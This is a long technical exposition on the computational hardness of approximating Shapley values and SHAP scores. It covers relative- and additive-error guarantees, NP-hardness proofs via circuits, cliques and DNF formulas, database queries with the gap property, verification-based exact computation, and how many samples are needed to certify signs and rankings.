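γ = nR/‖φ‖² = C(n, s) − 1

For n = 20 and s = 10, γ is 184,755, whereas it was mostly below 1 on real data. Reducing the Euclidean error to half the vector's length requires εγ = 0.25, so ε must be about 1.4 × 10^(−6). The bound is correct but useless for this function, because at δ = 0.05 the term n/(εδ) is about 296 million, some 280 times the number of evaluations needed for enumeration, even before multiplying by the unspecified constant.

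The underlying theorem's condition on prediction error is still easy to meet. The all-zero vector's prediction error is only 0.0005% above the minimum, so it meets the condition for any realistic ε, even though its estimate of every Shapley value is off by 100%. Musco and Witter compare this to set cover, an NP-hard optimisation problem, where approximation algorithms look for a solution whose objective value is close to optimal but which may look nothing like the optimal solution.

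### When the function comes with a description

Finding T can be hard even for someone who can read how v works and so might not need to query every coalition. Suppose v is a Boolean circuit with one input per feature, set to 1 if the feature is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any coalition makes the circuit output 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Musco and Witter conclude that approximating the Shapley values to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

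Their argument considers circuits that accept at most one coalition. If a circuit accepts several, the coalitions' contributions to a Shapley value can cancel. For example, with 20 features, the earlier rule that accepts every coalition with an odd number of features gives every feature a Shapley value of zero. To prevent this cancellation, we can add a feature x and use a new circuit that outputs 1 exactly when x is present and the old circuit accepts the coalition formed by the other features present. Adding x to a coalition S then changes the output by the old circuit's value on S, which is never negative. The Shapley value of x is a sum of these values with positive weights, so it is zero exactly when the old circuit accepts nothing. A fast deterministic algorithm with a relative guarantee would therefore imply P = NP, and a fast randomised one would imply NP = RP.

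Marzouk and colleagues used the same device to prove hardness for ensembles of decision trees that vote on a class. They start from a logical formula with m clauses, each an OR of up to three features or negated features, and ask whether some input satisfies all the clauses. For each clause, one tree votes 1 if the clause holds and an extra feature x is "yes". Another m − 1 trees always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every clause holds and x is "yes". If the explained input is all "yes" and the baseline is all "no", x has a positive Shapley value exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

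### DNF formulas and the score of an added feature

Satisfiability is easy for DNF formulas, since it is enough to find one term that does not contradict itself. Their SHAP scores nevertheless have no FPRAS unless NP = RP. Arenas and colleagues proved the stronger result that, unless NP = RP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fixed relative error, such as 90%.

The proof takes any DNF formula F over n features and adds a new feature x to make the formula "F or x". All inputs are equally likely, and the explained input e has x = yes. Consider a coalition S without x. If x joins it, the formula is certainly true and v is 1. Before x joins, x is "no" half the time, and the formula is then false whenever F is false. The change when x joins is therefore

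½ × (the fraction of inputs agreeing with e on S for which F is false)

The score of x is zero exactly when F is always true. If F is always true, every change is zero, so the score is zero. If F is false for at least one input, the change at the empty coalition is positive and no other change is negative, so the score is positive.

For example, let F be "(a and b) or (not a)", which is false only when a is "yes" and b is "no", and let e be all "yes".

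| Coalition S | Share of inputs with F false | Change when x joins | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| a, b | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The score of x is 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12. Adding the term "not b" to F makes F always true, so the score drops to zero.

Deciding whether a DNF formula F is always true is as hard as satisfiability. Negating F gives an AND of ORs, and F is always true exactly when no input satisfies this negation. With probability at least 3/4, an algorithm with a relative error below 100% returns zero exactly when the true score is zero. It would therefore solve satisfiability with an error probability of at most 1/4, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. This would put NP inside BPP, and Ker-I Ko proved in 1982 that NP = RP would follow.

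The positive scores can be extremely small. If F is false for only one input, and that input differs from e in every feature of F, only the empty coalition contributes, and the score of x is 1/((n + 1) × 2^(n + 1)). For n = 50, the algorithm would have to distinguish a score of about 9 × 10^(−18) from zero.

### Monotone formulas with two features per term

A monotone DNF formula contains no negated features, so it is false when every feature is "no". No such formula F is therefore true for every input, and the score of x in "F or x" is always positive, so the proof above does not apply. Arenas and colleagues still proved the same result for monotone formulas with at most two features per term, using a problem about graphs.

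A clique is a set of nodes in a graph that are all joined to each other. The empty set and single nodes count as cliques. For a given graph, the formula F has one feature per node and a term "a and b" for each pair of nodes a and b that are not joined. An input selects the nodes whose features are "yes". F is true exactly when the selection contains a pair that is not joined, so the satisfying assignments of "not F" are the cliques.

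By the calculation above, the score of x in "F or x" for the all-yes input is half the probability that a random set of nodes is a clique. The set contains every node that comes before x in a random ordering, plus each remaining node with probability ½. The score of x is therefore higher when the graph has more and larger cliques.

The proof relies on the fact that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of m nodes from graphs whose cliques all have at most m/3 nodes. This follows from the PCP theorem. The score of x alone might not distinguish these graphs, because many small cliques could raise it as much as one large clique.

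Copying the nodes solves this problem. The new graph has r copies of each node, joined to one another and to all copies of the node's neighbours. A clique of j nodes in the old graph corresponds to (2^r − 1)^j cliques in the new one, because one can choose any non-empty set of copies for each of its nodes. Every extra node in a clique therefore multiplies this number by almost 2^r. The old graph has n nodes and so at most 2^n cliques, whatever the value of r. When r is large enough, a single clique of the largest size therefore corresponds to more cliques in the new graph than all the smaller cliques combined.

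Arenas and colleagues derived these bounds on the score of x:

- if the old graph has a clique of m nodes, the score is at least 2^(mr) / [ (nr + 1) × 2^(nr + 1) ]
- if all its cliques have at most m/3 nodes, the score is at most 2^(2mr/3 + n) / 2^(nr + 1)

The second bound contains 2mr/3 instead of mr/3 because it must also cover coalitions that already lie inside a clique, which make a clique more likely. The proof therefore starts from a gap of m against m/3, since a gap of m against m/2 would vanish in these bounds. With r = n² copies, the first bound exceeds the second by a factor of at least 2^(mn²/3 − n) / (n³ + 1), which grows beyond any constant as n increases.

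Two graphs with ten nodes each illustrate the effect. The first has a clique of six nodes and four isolated nodes. The second has four separate edges and two isolated nodes, so its largest cliques have two nodes. The table below gives the score of x for each graph, calculated from the formulas of Arenas and colleagues.

| Copies of each node | Six-node clique | Four separate edges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
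| 1 | 0.0063 | 0.00084 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^(−14) | 2.0 × 10^(−26) | 5 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 5 × 10^(−124) | 4 × 10^(−244) | 10^120 |

An algorithm with a relative error of 99% could return anything from 1% to 199% of the true score, but it would still distinguish any two scores that differ by a factor of more than 199. One could make n² copies of each node and use the algorithm to solve the clique problem in polynomial time with a bounded chance of error. Exhaustive search can solve the small graphs for which the bounds still overlap. Therefore, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed relative error between 0 and 1 for these formulas.

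Negating a classifier changes the sign of every score but not its magnitude, so the theorem also covers formulas made only of rules such as "never a and b together". Such formulas are trivial to satisfy by setting every feature to false. If terms may have three features, then under the same assumption, no fast algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the higher score.

### Counting and sampling on the same formulas

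Karp and colleagues' algorithm can count the inputs that such a formula accepts to within any relative error. It lists, in effect, the inputs that satisfy each term. For "(a and b) or c", the first term has two such inputs and the second has four, which makes six entries. The algorithm draws a random entry and checks whether its term is the first one that the input satisfies. Exactly one entry per accepted input passes, so five of the six entries pass in this example. The algorithm estimates this fraction from repeated draws and multiplies it by six to estimate the number of accepted inputs. With t terms, the chance of passing is at least 1/t, so passing is never a rare event, and a number of draws proportional to t/ε² is enough for relative error ε.

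SHAP scores depend on the rejected inputs rather than the accepted ones. By the earlier identity, the scores of an accepted input sum to the rejected fraction, and the score of x in "F or x" is a weighted count of the inputs that F rejects. A small relative error in the accepted fraction can cause a very large relative error in the rejected fraction.

With ten copies of each node in the two example graphs, each formula has 100 features and about 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs. The formula for the six-node clique rejects about 10^18 of them, and the formula for the four edges rejects about 4 million, so the numbers of accepted inputs agree to about 12 digits. To tell these numbers apart, Karp and colleagues' algorithm would need a relative error of about 10^(−12), and hence at least 10^24 draws.

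An additive sampler meets its guarantee on these formulas because it does not have to distinguish the two graphs. For each random ordering with one random completion, it records a change of 1 for x if the formula was false before x joined, and 0 otherwise. The probability of recording a 1 equals x's score, which is about 10^(−14) for the six-node clique and far smaller for the four edges. With a million orderings, the sampler will almost certainly record only zeros and return 0 for x in both cases. Each estimate is then within 10^(−13) of the true score, well inside a tolerance of 0.01, but its relative error is 100%.

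### What this means for neural networks

The problem is also hard for neural networks because they can compute the same formulas. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that one can turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of its inputs.

A simple ReLU network can compute the monotone formulas above. Its inputs are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For each term "a and b", a hidden unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 if both features are "yes" and 0 otherwise. If z is the sum of these units and x, the network outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − z), which is 1 if x or any term is true and 0 otherwise. For the six-node clique with ten copies of each node, the network has 101 inputs and about 3,000 hidden units, which is small by current standards. A relative guarantee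 for all ReLU networks would have to cover these networks, so no fast algorithm can provide one unless NP = RP.

The theorems of Arenas and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data, but their proof also works with a fixed baseline. If the explained input is all "yes" and the baseline is all "no", adding x to a coalition S changes the output of "F or x" by 1 when F is false for the input whose "yes" answers are exactly S, and by 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of x is again zero exactly when F is always true. The same holds for the marginal method, since a fixed baseline is the marginal method with a single reference row.

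These are worst-case results, which matters in practice. They rule out an algorithm that succeeds on every network in the class, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The networks in the proofs are built to encode clique or satisfiability problems, and ordinary training is not designed to produce such networks.

Exact Shapley values can be easy to compute for large families of networks within a class that is hard in general. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. They proved that these values can be computed in polynomial time if the network's width is bounded, even if it is deep, but that the problem remains hard if only the depth is bounded.

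Exact computation has also succeeded on some trained networks with far too many coalitions to enumerate. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, adapted methods from neural network verification, which prove limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, works as follows:

1. Start with all coalitions in one group, and compute a lower and an upper bound on v that hold for the whole group.
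2. Combine the bounds with the weights in the Shapley formula to get a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value.
3. Pick a group whose bounds are still loose, choose a feature, and split the group into the coalitions that contain it and those that do not.
4. Compute new bounds for the two smaller groups, and repeat until the bounds on the Shapley values are tight enough.

If v is constant on a group, the two bounds can meet without any further splitting. The hidden coalition shows how much this can save. A single ReLU unit can compute that function:

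max(0, members of T present − outsiders present − s + 1)

If every coalition in a group lacks a member of T or includes a feature outside T, the sum inside the unit is at most 0, so v is 0 throughout the group. Each split on a feature therefore leaves only one group where v is still undetermined. With 20 features, 20 splits give the exact Shapley values, whereas an algorithm that can only query v needs at least 166,000 calls.

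Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using 64 patches of each image as features. These features form more than 10^19 coalitions, but the algorithm found the exact Shapley values for one image in 34 seconds because v was constant over many coalitions. On tabular data, it computed exact values for networks with up to 25 features. For a network with 60 features that classifies sonar signals, it took 13 seconds to find every Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output, but did not reach 1% within ten minutes. These tolerances are additive because they are fractions of the output, not of each Shapley value, so the sign of a small value may remain unknown.

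The number of features did not determine the running time. On a mushroom data set, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with tanh, a smooth activation function. On three other data sets with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP could not find tight bounds.

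## Special cases where relative error can be guaranteed

All the hardness proofs above involve Shapley values that can be exponentially small. For some value functions, however, every Shapley value is either exactly zero or reasonably large, so ordinary sampling also gives a relative-error guarantee.

### From additive to relative error

Suppose every nonzero Shapley value is at least β in absolute value. An additive error of εβ is then a relative error of at most ε for every nonzero value, since εβ ≤ ε|φ_i|. A value of zero needs an estimate of exactly zero, and rounding takes care of that. If ε is below ½, estimates of zero values lie within β/2 of zero and all others lie outside, so one can replace everything within β/2 by zero. The Hoeffding bound for sampled orderings then gives a relative guarantee for all n features after

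M ≥ (2/(ε²β²)) ln(2n/δ)

orderings. If β is at least one over a polynomial in n, this is an FPRAS. For 20 features, β = 0.01, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, it takes 13.4 million orderings.

The cost falls if every change in v lies between 0 and 1. The variance of such a change is at most its mean, so small Shapley values come with little noise. Chernoff's bound uses this fact and needs only

M ≥ (3/(ε²β)) ln(2n/δ)

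orderings, which grows as 1/β instead of 1/β².

### Facts in a database

Database researchers have found a large family of value functions with a known β. The players are facts, which are rows in database tables, and v(S) is 1 if a yes-or-no query is true on the facts in S and 0 otherwise. Facts that the user takes for granted are always present and are not players.

A conjunctive query is a list of patterns that database facts must match together. For example, "Is any listed student registered for a course?" has two patterns, a student fact and a registration for the same student. Livshits and colleagues proved that for any fixed conjunctive query, a fact's Shapley value is either zero or at least the reciprocal of a polynomial in the size of the database. Later papers call this the gap property.

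To prove it, take a query with k patterns and suppose that adding fact f to some coalition E changes the answer from no to yes. At most k facts are enough to match all the patterns, and f must be among them, or the answer on E would already have been yes. The other players among them form a coalition T of at most k − 1 facts inside E. The answer on T is no, because T is part of E and extra facts never turn a yes into a no. Adding f to T makes it yes. So f changes the answer in every ordering that starts with the facts of T followed by f. With m players and k − 1 facts in T, the probability of such an ordering is

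(k − 1)! (m − k)! / m!

and a smaller T only makes it larger when m is much larger than k. For fixed k, this is at least 1/m^k. A fact with a Shapley value of zero never changes the answer, so the sampler returns exactly zero for it without rounding. Conjunctive queries therefore have an FPRAS, and so do unions of them, which are true if any one of several conjunctive queries is true. The result extends to counting the answers to a query, because the Shapley values for the separate answers add up.

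A value can equal this floor. Suppose the student example has 100 facts as players. Of these, 98 list students whose registrations we take as given, and the other two are a student fact for Ana and Ana's registration. Any of the 98 facts makes the answer yes by itself. Ana's student fact changes the answer only if it comes second in the ordering, right after her registration, which has probability 1/100 × 1/99 = 1/9,900. Each of the 98 facts has a value of about 0.01. Estimating the value of Ana's student fact to within 10% requires an additive error of at most 1/99,000.

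The next table gives the number of orderings that guarantees a 10% relative error for all 100 facts at δ = 5%. The Hoeffding column already uses the fact that the changes lie between 0 and 1.

| Patterns in the query | Smallest nonzero value | Orderings, Hoeffding | Orderings, Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/100 | 4.1 million | 250,000 |
| 2 | 1/9,900 | 41 billion | 25 million |
| 3 | 1/485,100 | 98 trillion | 1.2 billion |
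| 4 | about 1/15.7 million | 10^17 | 39 billion |

All of these numbers are polynomial in the number of facts, but the exponent grows with the number of patterns. With two patterns, Chernoff's bound keeps the computation manageable, but with four, the guarantee is of little practical use. Only one fact in each ordering changes the query's answer from no to yes, and a binary search finds it in seven evaluations, so the 25 million orderings needed for two patterns take about 170 million evaluations.

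Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, also note that the sampling scheme appears hard to implement in practice. They propose a different score, which adds up weights over the minimal sets of facts that make the query true. This score is also a Shapley value, but for a different value function v, and it can be computed exactly in polynomial time for every fixed union of conjunctive queries.

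The same floor of 1/(m(m − 1)) applies when v is 1 if some facts contradict each other and 0 otherwise. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* reports this for rules such as "each employee has one department". Under such rules, two facts are enough for a contradiction, so the proof works as before. The survey's results also show why v itself must be easy to compute. Suppose v is instead the smallest number of facts whose deletion removes all contradictions. For some sets of rules, approximating this v closely is NP-hard. The Shapley values are never negative and add up to v(all), so a relative guarantee for each would give one for v(all). For those sets of rules, the Shapley values therefore have no FPRAS unless NP = RP.

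### Losing the gap through negation or long paths

The proof requires that adding a player never lowers v and that a bounded number of players is enough to make v equal 1. Queries with negation lack the first property. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits, 2020) gives the example of a query that checks whether some farmer exports a product to a country that does not grow it.

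Their construction of a tiny Shapley value also works for this query, with some adaptation. Ten farmers, each with one export, are always present and are not players. The 21 players are ten facts and 11 other farmers. Each fact states that the destination country grows the product, which rules out one of the ten exports. Nothing rules out the exports of the 11 farmers. The answer starts as yes, becomes no only if all ten "grows" facts arrive before any of the 11 farmers, and is permanently yes once one of those farmers arrives. A given farmer therefore changes the answer only if all ten "grows" facts come earlier and the ten other farmers come later. The probability of this is 10! × 10!/21!, or about 2.6 × 10^(−7). With 50 "grows" facts and 51 farmers, it is about 10^(−31).

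Reshef and colleagues proved that exponentially small values occur for every satisfiable conjunctive query that has a negated pattern, contains no constants, and has connected non-negated patterns. This rules out getting a relative-error guarantee from additive sampling, but another algorithm might still succeed. For one query, they ruled out every efficient algorithm. In their proof, a coalition encodes a truth assignment, and the query is true without fact f whenever the assignment violates a clause of a logical formula. Adding f always makes the query true. Hence f has a nonzero Shapley value exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and deciding this is NP-complete.

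That query uses the same table both with and without negation. Reshef and colleagues showed that if each table appears only with negation or only without it, as in the farmer query, whether a Shapley value is zero can be decided in polynomial time. They left open whether such queries have an FPRAS. According to the 2024 survey, no query with negation is known to have an FPRAS without also having the gap property.

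Path queries can lack the second property. Here the players are the edges of a directed graph with labelled edges, and v is 1 if the labels along some path between two given nodes spell a word in a given language. If the edges are flights, asking whether a destination can be reached in at most three flights corresponds to a finite language, and asking whether it can be reached at all corresponds to an infinite one. Both queries are monotone, since adding a flight never removes a route.

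*The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (Khalil, 2022) proves that an FPRAS exists when the regular language is finite. The longest word limits how many edges a path needs, so the earlier proof applies. For an infinite regular language, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bound on relative error unless NP = RP. If the query accepts every path from the source to the target and all edges are players, an edge has a positive value exactly when it lies on such a path that visits no node twice, and deciding this is NP-complete. The hardness extends to every infinite regular language because some of its words contain a segment that can repeat any number of times, and each edge of a hard graph can be replaced with a chain of edges that spells this segment.

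Khalil obtained the same division for queries that combine several path conditions, if none is redundant. It is an open question whether the infinite case becomes easier on acyclic graphs, because testing whether a value is zero takes polynomial time on those graphs.

### The same formula with two value functions

The database argument also applies to classifiers that are monotone DNF formulas with at most two features per term, such as "(a and b) or (b and c)", if we replace every missing feature with "no". A feature that is already "no" in the explained input then never changes the output. For a set S of the remaining features, v(S) is 1 exactly when S contains all the features of some term.

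Suppose adding feature i to some coalition makes the formula true. Then i completes a term. If i is the only feature in that term, it makes a difference whenever it comes first, which has probability 1/n. Otherwise, the term has one other feature j. The formula is false with j alone and true with i and j, so i makes a difference whenever j comes first and i second. Every Shapley value is therefore zero or at least 1/(n(n − 1)). By Chernoff's bound,

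M ≥ (3n(n − 1)/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

orderings guarantee a relative error of ε for all features, so sampling is an FPRAS.

Exact computation is still hard here, even when the features fall into two groups and every term contains one feature from each. In that case, the baseline Shapley values equal those of a database query such as "is a listed student registered for a listed course?", where the students and courses are the features and each registration is a term. Livshits and colleagues proved that computing the Shapley values for this query exactly is #P-hard.

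The SHAP scores of the same formulas have no FPRAS when all inputs are equally likely, unless NP = RP. The two graphs from the previous section show the difference. Their formulas have the form "F or x", where F has 100 features.

| Value of x | Six-node clique, ten copies | Four edges, ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features random | 1.1 × 10^(−14) | 2.0 × 10^(−26) |
| Missing features "no" | 0.029 | 0.022 |

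With random completions, F is almost always true before x is added, because about half the missing features are "yes", so some term nearly always holds. With the "no" baseline, F is false at the start of every ordering, and x changes F at least whenever it comes first. The Shapley value of x is therefore at least 1/101, and about 112,000 sampled orderings guarantee a relative error of at most 10% for x at δ = 5%.

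The proof as written requires the baseline to be "no". If the explained input changes some features from "no" to "yes" and others from "yes" to "no", the second group acts like the "grows" facts in the farmer example. Even a plain OR of 21 features can then have Shapley values of 2.6 × 10^(−7). Those values are easy to calculate exactly by symmetry, but additive sampling can no longer give a relative-error guarantee with a reasonable number of samples.

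### Value functions with more structure

A bound on each feature's largest change can replace the gap property. Liben-Nowell and colleagues proved that monotone supermodular games have an FPRAS. In a supermodular game, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Player i's largest change is therefore the one it makes when it comes last:

c_i = v(all) − v(all except i)

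Player i comes last in a fraction 1/n of the orderings, where its change is c_i. Its other changes are never negative, so φ_i is at least c_i/n. If c_i is zero, φ_i is also zero. Otherwise, dividing the changes by c_i puts them between 0 and 1, with a mean of at least 1/n. For 100 players, 250,000 orderings then guarantee a relative error of at most 10% for every player at δ = 5%. The guarantee holds even if the Shapley values are extremely small in units of v, because c_i shrinks with them.

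The same argument, reversed, covers monotone games with diminishing returns, where a player adds the most when it joins first. Many models fit neither description. In the loan example, debt can lower the output, and income adds 0.33 on its own but only 0.21 after savings. Liben-Nowell and colleagues also proved that, without both monotonicity and supermodularity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a relative error in general.

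Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied games in which the players are data owners and v measures how useful their pooled data is. They keep one owner's data fixed and let the number of owners, I, grow. Their results assume that

- the other owners' datasets are independent draws from one population of datasets of bounded size
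- v is a smooth function of the average of certain bounded features over the pooled data
- the fixed owner's data differs from the population in a direction that affects v to first order.

Adding a fixed dataset to k others changes the pooled average by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k. Averaging this over all coalition sizes gives a Shapley value proportional to (log I)/I, where I is the number of data owners. The relative error of an estimate therefore goes to zero if its additive error shrinks faster than (log I)/I. An estimate from sampled orderings meets this condition if the number of orderings grows faster than I²/(log I)², which is about 21,000 for 1,000 owners and 1.2 million for 10,000.

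In a simulation with up to 3,500 owners, the relative error from sampling orderings fell faster than this analysis predicts, because a dataset's contribution varies less when it joins a large coalition. Tamine and colleagues measured that error against their formula for the leading term because exact values were infeasible to compute. The theorem gives no error bound for a particular number of owners. It also excludes owners whose first-order effect is zero, and their values may be much smaller than (log I)/I.

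### Stopping when the estimate is large enough

Without a known floor, a user can keep sampling until an estimate is large compared with its uncertainty. One such rule checks the estimates after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on orderings. At the k-th check, after M orderings, it calculates

w = √(2L/M), with L = ln(2nk(k + 1)/δ)

and it stops for feature i once |est_i| ≥ (1 + 1/ε)w. The k-th check uses δ/(k(k + 1)) of the failure probability, and these shares add up to δ over all checks. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within w of its true value at every check. When the rule stops, |φ_i| is then at least |est_i| − w ≥ w/ε, so the error w is at most ε|φ_i|.

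If the error bounds hold, the rule stops no later than the first check at which w ≤ |φ_i|/(2 + 1/ε). The numbers below follow from this condition for 50 features, ε = 25% and δ = 5%.

| True value | Stops by |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16,384 orderings |
| 0.02 | 4.2 million |
| 0.001 | 1.1 billion |
| 0 | never |

The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/φ_i², so it increases without limit as φ_i approaches zero. At φ_i = 0, the estimate stays within w of zero and never reaches the stopping threshold of (1 + 1/ε)w. No other rule can avoid this problem for arbitrary v, by the earlier argument about one hidden coalition.

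If all changes lie between 0 and 1, a stopping rule that Paul Dagum, Richard Karp and colleagues published in 2000 reduces the number of orderings needed, making it roughly proportional to 1/φ_i. Sampling stops when the recorded changes add up to a fixed total, and the estimate is that total divided by the number of orderings sampled. For one feature, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the fixed total is about 1,167. In the student example, this takes about 114,000 orderings on average for each of the 98 ordinary facts and 11.6 million for Ana's. The user does not need to know the floor, but if a fact's value is zero, the sum of its changes never grows and sampling never stops.

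A known floor β solves this, because the true value must be zero once w is below β/2 and the estimate is within β/2 of zero. Without a floor, the user can accept a mixed guarantee that the error is at most the larger of ε|φ_i| and a fixed ε₀. The first rule then also stops when w ≤ ε₀. For the 50 features above and ε₀ = 0.005, it needs at most 2.1 million orderings, however small the Shapley values are.

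## Getting signs and rankings right

People who read a Shapley explanation seldom need the exact values. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) report in *SHAP@k* that lenders usually comply by listing the features that counted most against the applicant. Goldwasser and Hooker give the example of a scientist who predicts disease risk from genetic profiles and then studies the genes with the highest scores. Whether a gene ranks third or thirtieth matters much more to that scientist than whether it scores 0.031 or 0.034.

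Estimating every Shapley value with a relative error below 100% would guarantee correct signs, but no efficient method can achieve this in general. Determining only the signs is a weaker requirement, yet it is just as hard in the worst case.

### What an additive bound settles

Suppose every estimate est_i is within ε of the true Shapley value φ_i. Then φ_i is positive if est_i is above ε and negative if est_i is below −ε. If est_i exceeds est_j by more than 2ε, then φ_i is larger than φ_j. The 2ε rule also works for rankings by absolute value, because taking absolute values never increases an error.

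An estimate within ε of the true value can have the correct sign even when the user cannot confirm it. For example, if the true value is 1.5ε, the estimate lies between 0.5ε and 2.5ε, so its sign is always correct, but a user who sees 0.5ε cannot rule out a negative true value. The user is guaranteed to be able to confirm the sign only if the true value is more than 2ε from zero, and the order of two values only if the true values are more than 4ε apart.

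### A sign that few queries can find

The function that Musco and Witter used against relative error is 0 on every coalition except one hidden coalition T. Suppose v(T) is +1 or −1, each with probability ½. Then the features in T have Shapley values with the same sign as v(T), and the other features have Shapley values with the opposite sign.

Until an algorithm queries T, every call returns zero, and any given feature's value is equally likely to be positive or negative. If T is a random coalition of size s, then Q calls find it with probability at most Q/C(n, s), so the algorithm outputs the correct sign with probability at most ½ + Q/(2C(n, s)). A failure probability of δ therefore requires at least (1 − 2δ) × C(n, s) calls, the same number as for relative error. The earlier argument relied on the difficulty of telling a tiny value from zero, but this bound holds even if the value is guaranteed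 to be nonzero.

The same function makes two features hard to rank. If T contains exactly one of them, that feature ranks above the other when v(T) is +1 and below it when v(T) is −1.

### Weighing graphs against each other

Comparing features can also be hard when the algorithm can read the model's description. Arenas and colleagues proved this for monotone DNF formulas with at most three features per term, with all inputs equally likely. For these formulas, the problem of deciding which of two features has the higher SHAP score is not in BPP unless NP = RP.

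The proof uses comparisons to estimate a score. One comparison shows only which of two scores is larger, but comparing an unknown score with a set of known ones gives a rough estimate of its value. The score to estimate comes from the earlier proof about cliques. For a graph G, the formula F_G is true when the selected nodes include a pair that is not joined. The score of x in "F_G or x", written c(G), is half the probability that a random set of nodes is a clique.

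The balance relies on a formula for the difference between two Shapley values:

φ_i − φ_j = the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

S is a random coalition of the other n − 2 features, with its size first chosen uniformly from 0 to n − 2. In the loan example, income minus savings is 0.63 − 0.62 = 0.01 when S is empty and 0.64 − 0.57 = 0.07 when S contains debt. The average is 0.04, which is 0.30 − 0.26.

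Now take two graphs G and H on the same nodes, add two features x and y, and form

(F_H and x) or (F_G and y)

Each term has at most three features and none of them is negated. In the explained input, x and y are "no" and all other features are "yes". Once the model knows that y is "no", only "F_H and x" can make the formula true. Since x is "yes" half the time, the expected output is half the probability that F_H is true. Knowing that x is "no" leaves half the probability that F_G is true. Averaging the difference over S gives

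φ_y − φ_x = c(G) − c(H)

so y has the higher score exactly when G is the heavier graph.

For the standard weights, Arenas and colleagues use graphs with t isolated nodes and a clique of the remaining n − t. Counting the cliques gives such a graph the weight

1 / ((t + 1) × 2^(t + 1)) + t(n + 2) / (n(n + 1) × 2^(n + 1))

(Their own formula leaves out part of the second term, but the proof works either way.) The proof considers only graphs with at least two isolated nodes. Adding edges to a graph can only make it heavier, so every such graph weighs at least as much as n isolated nodes and at most as much as the standard weight with t = 2. An algorithm for comparing scores can therefore measure G as follows:

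1. Compare G with the standard weights for t = 2, 3, 4 and so on, until G is heavier.
2. Return the midpoint between that weight and the one before it.

Each weight is at most 8/3 times the next one, so the midpoint is off by at most 5/6 of the true value. There are fewer than n comparisons, and repeating each one and taking the majority answer makes the chance of any mistake small. This would give a fast approximation of c(G) with a relative error below 90%, which the earlier proof rules out unless NP = RP.

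The graph from the earlier example, with four separate edges and two isolated nodes, weighs 0.00084. This falls between the standard weights for t = 7 (0.00086) and t = 8 (0.00064). The procedure returns 0.00075, about 11% too low. Even this estimate requires the balance to detect the difference of 0.00002 between the graph and the t = 7 weight, and in larger graphs the differences can be exponentially small.

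### From comparisons back to a single sign

In these monotone formulas, the signs of the scores are easy to determine, but their order is hard. When features are independent, learning that a feature is "yes" cannot lower the expected output, so "yes" features never have negative scores and "no" features never have positive ones. A score is zero only if the formula ignores the feature. The ignored features are those that no longer appear after deleting every term that contains all the features of another term.

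Negating one feature is enough to make signs hard. Replace y with "not x" in the formula above:

(F_H and x) or (F_G and not x)

and let x be "yes" in the explained input. Before x joins a coalition, the expected output is the average of the probabilities that F_H and F_G are true. Afterwards, it is the probability for F_H alone. The score of x is therefore c(G) − c(H), and its sign shows which graph is heavier. The standard weights then complete the argument as before. Unless NP = RP, no fast algorithm can reliably tell positive scores from negative ones for DNF formulas with three literals per term, even if it may answer anything when the score is exactly zero.

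The earlier proofs for "F or x" and for the voting tree ensembles of Marzouk and colleagues show that it is hard to tell a positive Shapley value from zero. The value is never negative in those constructions.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a Shapley score exceeds a given threshold, even for a model that simply returns one of its features, if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution. In such a distribution, given the value of one feature, the others are independent. The proof encodes a list of whole numbers as features so that the score exceeds a threshold near ½ exactly when the list can be split into two parts with equal sums. The score is positive whether or not such a split exists, so the theorem does not establish how hard it is to find a score's sign under these distributions.

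*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) examines the signs of scores when users do not know the exact feature distribution. For decision trees, it proves that deciding whether a feature's score changes sign within a given range of distributions is NP-hard. Computing a tree's scores for any single distribution with independent features takes polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from searching the range.

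### How the margin sets the sample size

None of these results prevents sampling from settling signs and orders when the margins are large. If g is the margin, a certified sign needs ε = g/2 and a certified order needs ε = g/4. Putting these into the Hoeffding bound for sampled orderings gives

M ≥ (8/g²) ln(2n/δ) for a sign, and M ≥ (32/g²) ln(2n/δ) for an order

The next table shows the number of orderings needed for 20 features and δ = 5%. The rows marked "correct" require only that the estimates be right, not that the user can tell they are.

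| Result | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 1,340 | 134,000 |
| Certified sign | 5,350 | 535,000 |
| Correct order | 5,350 | 535,000 |
| Certified order | 21,400 | 2.14 million |

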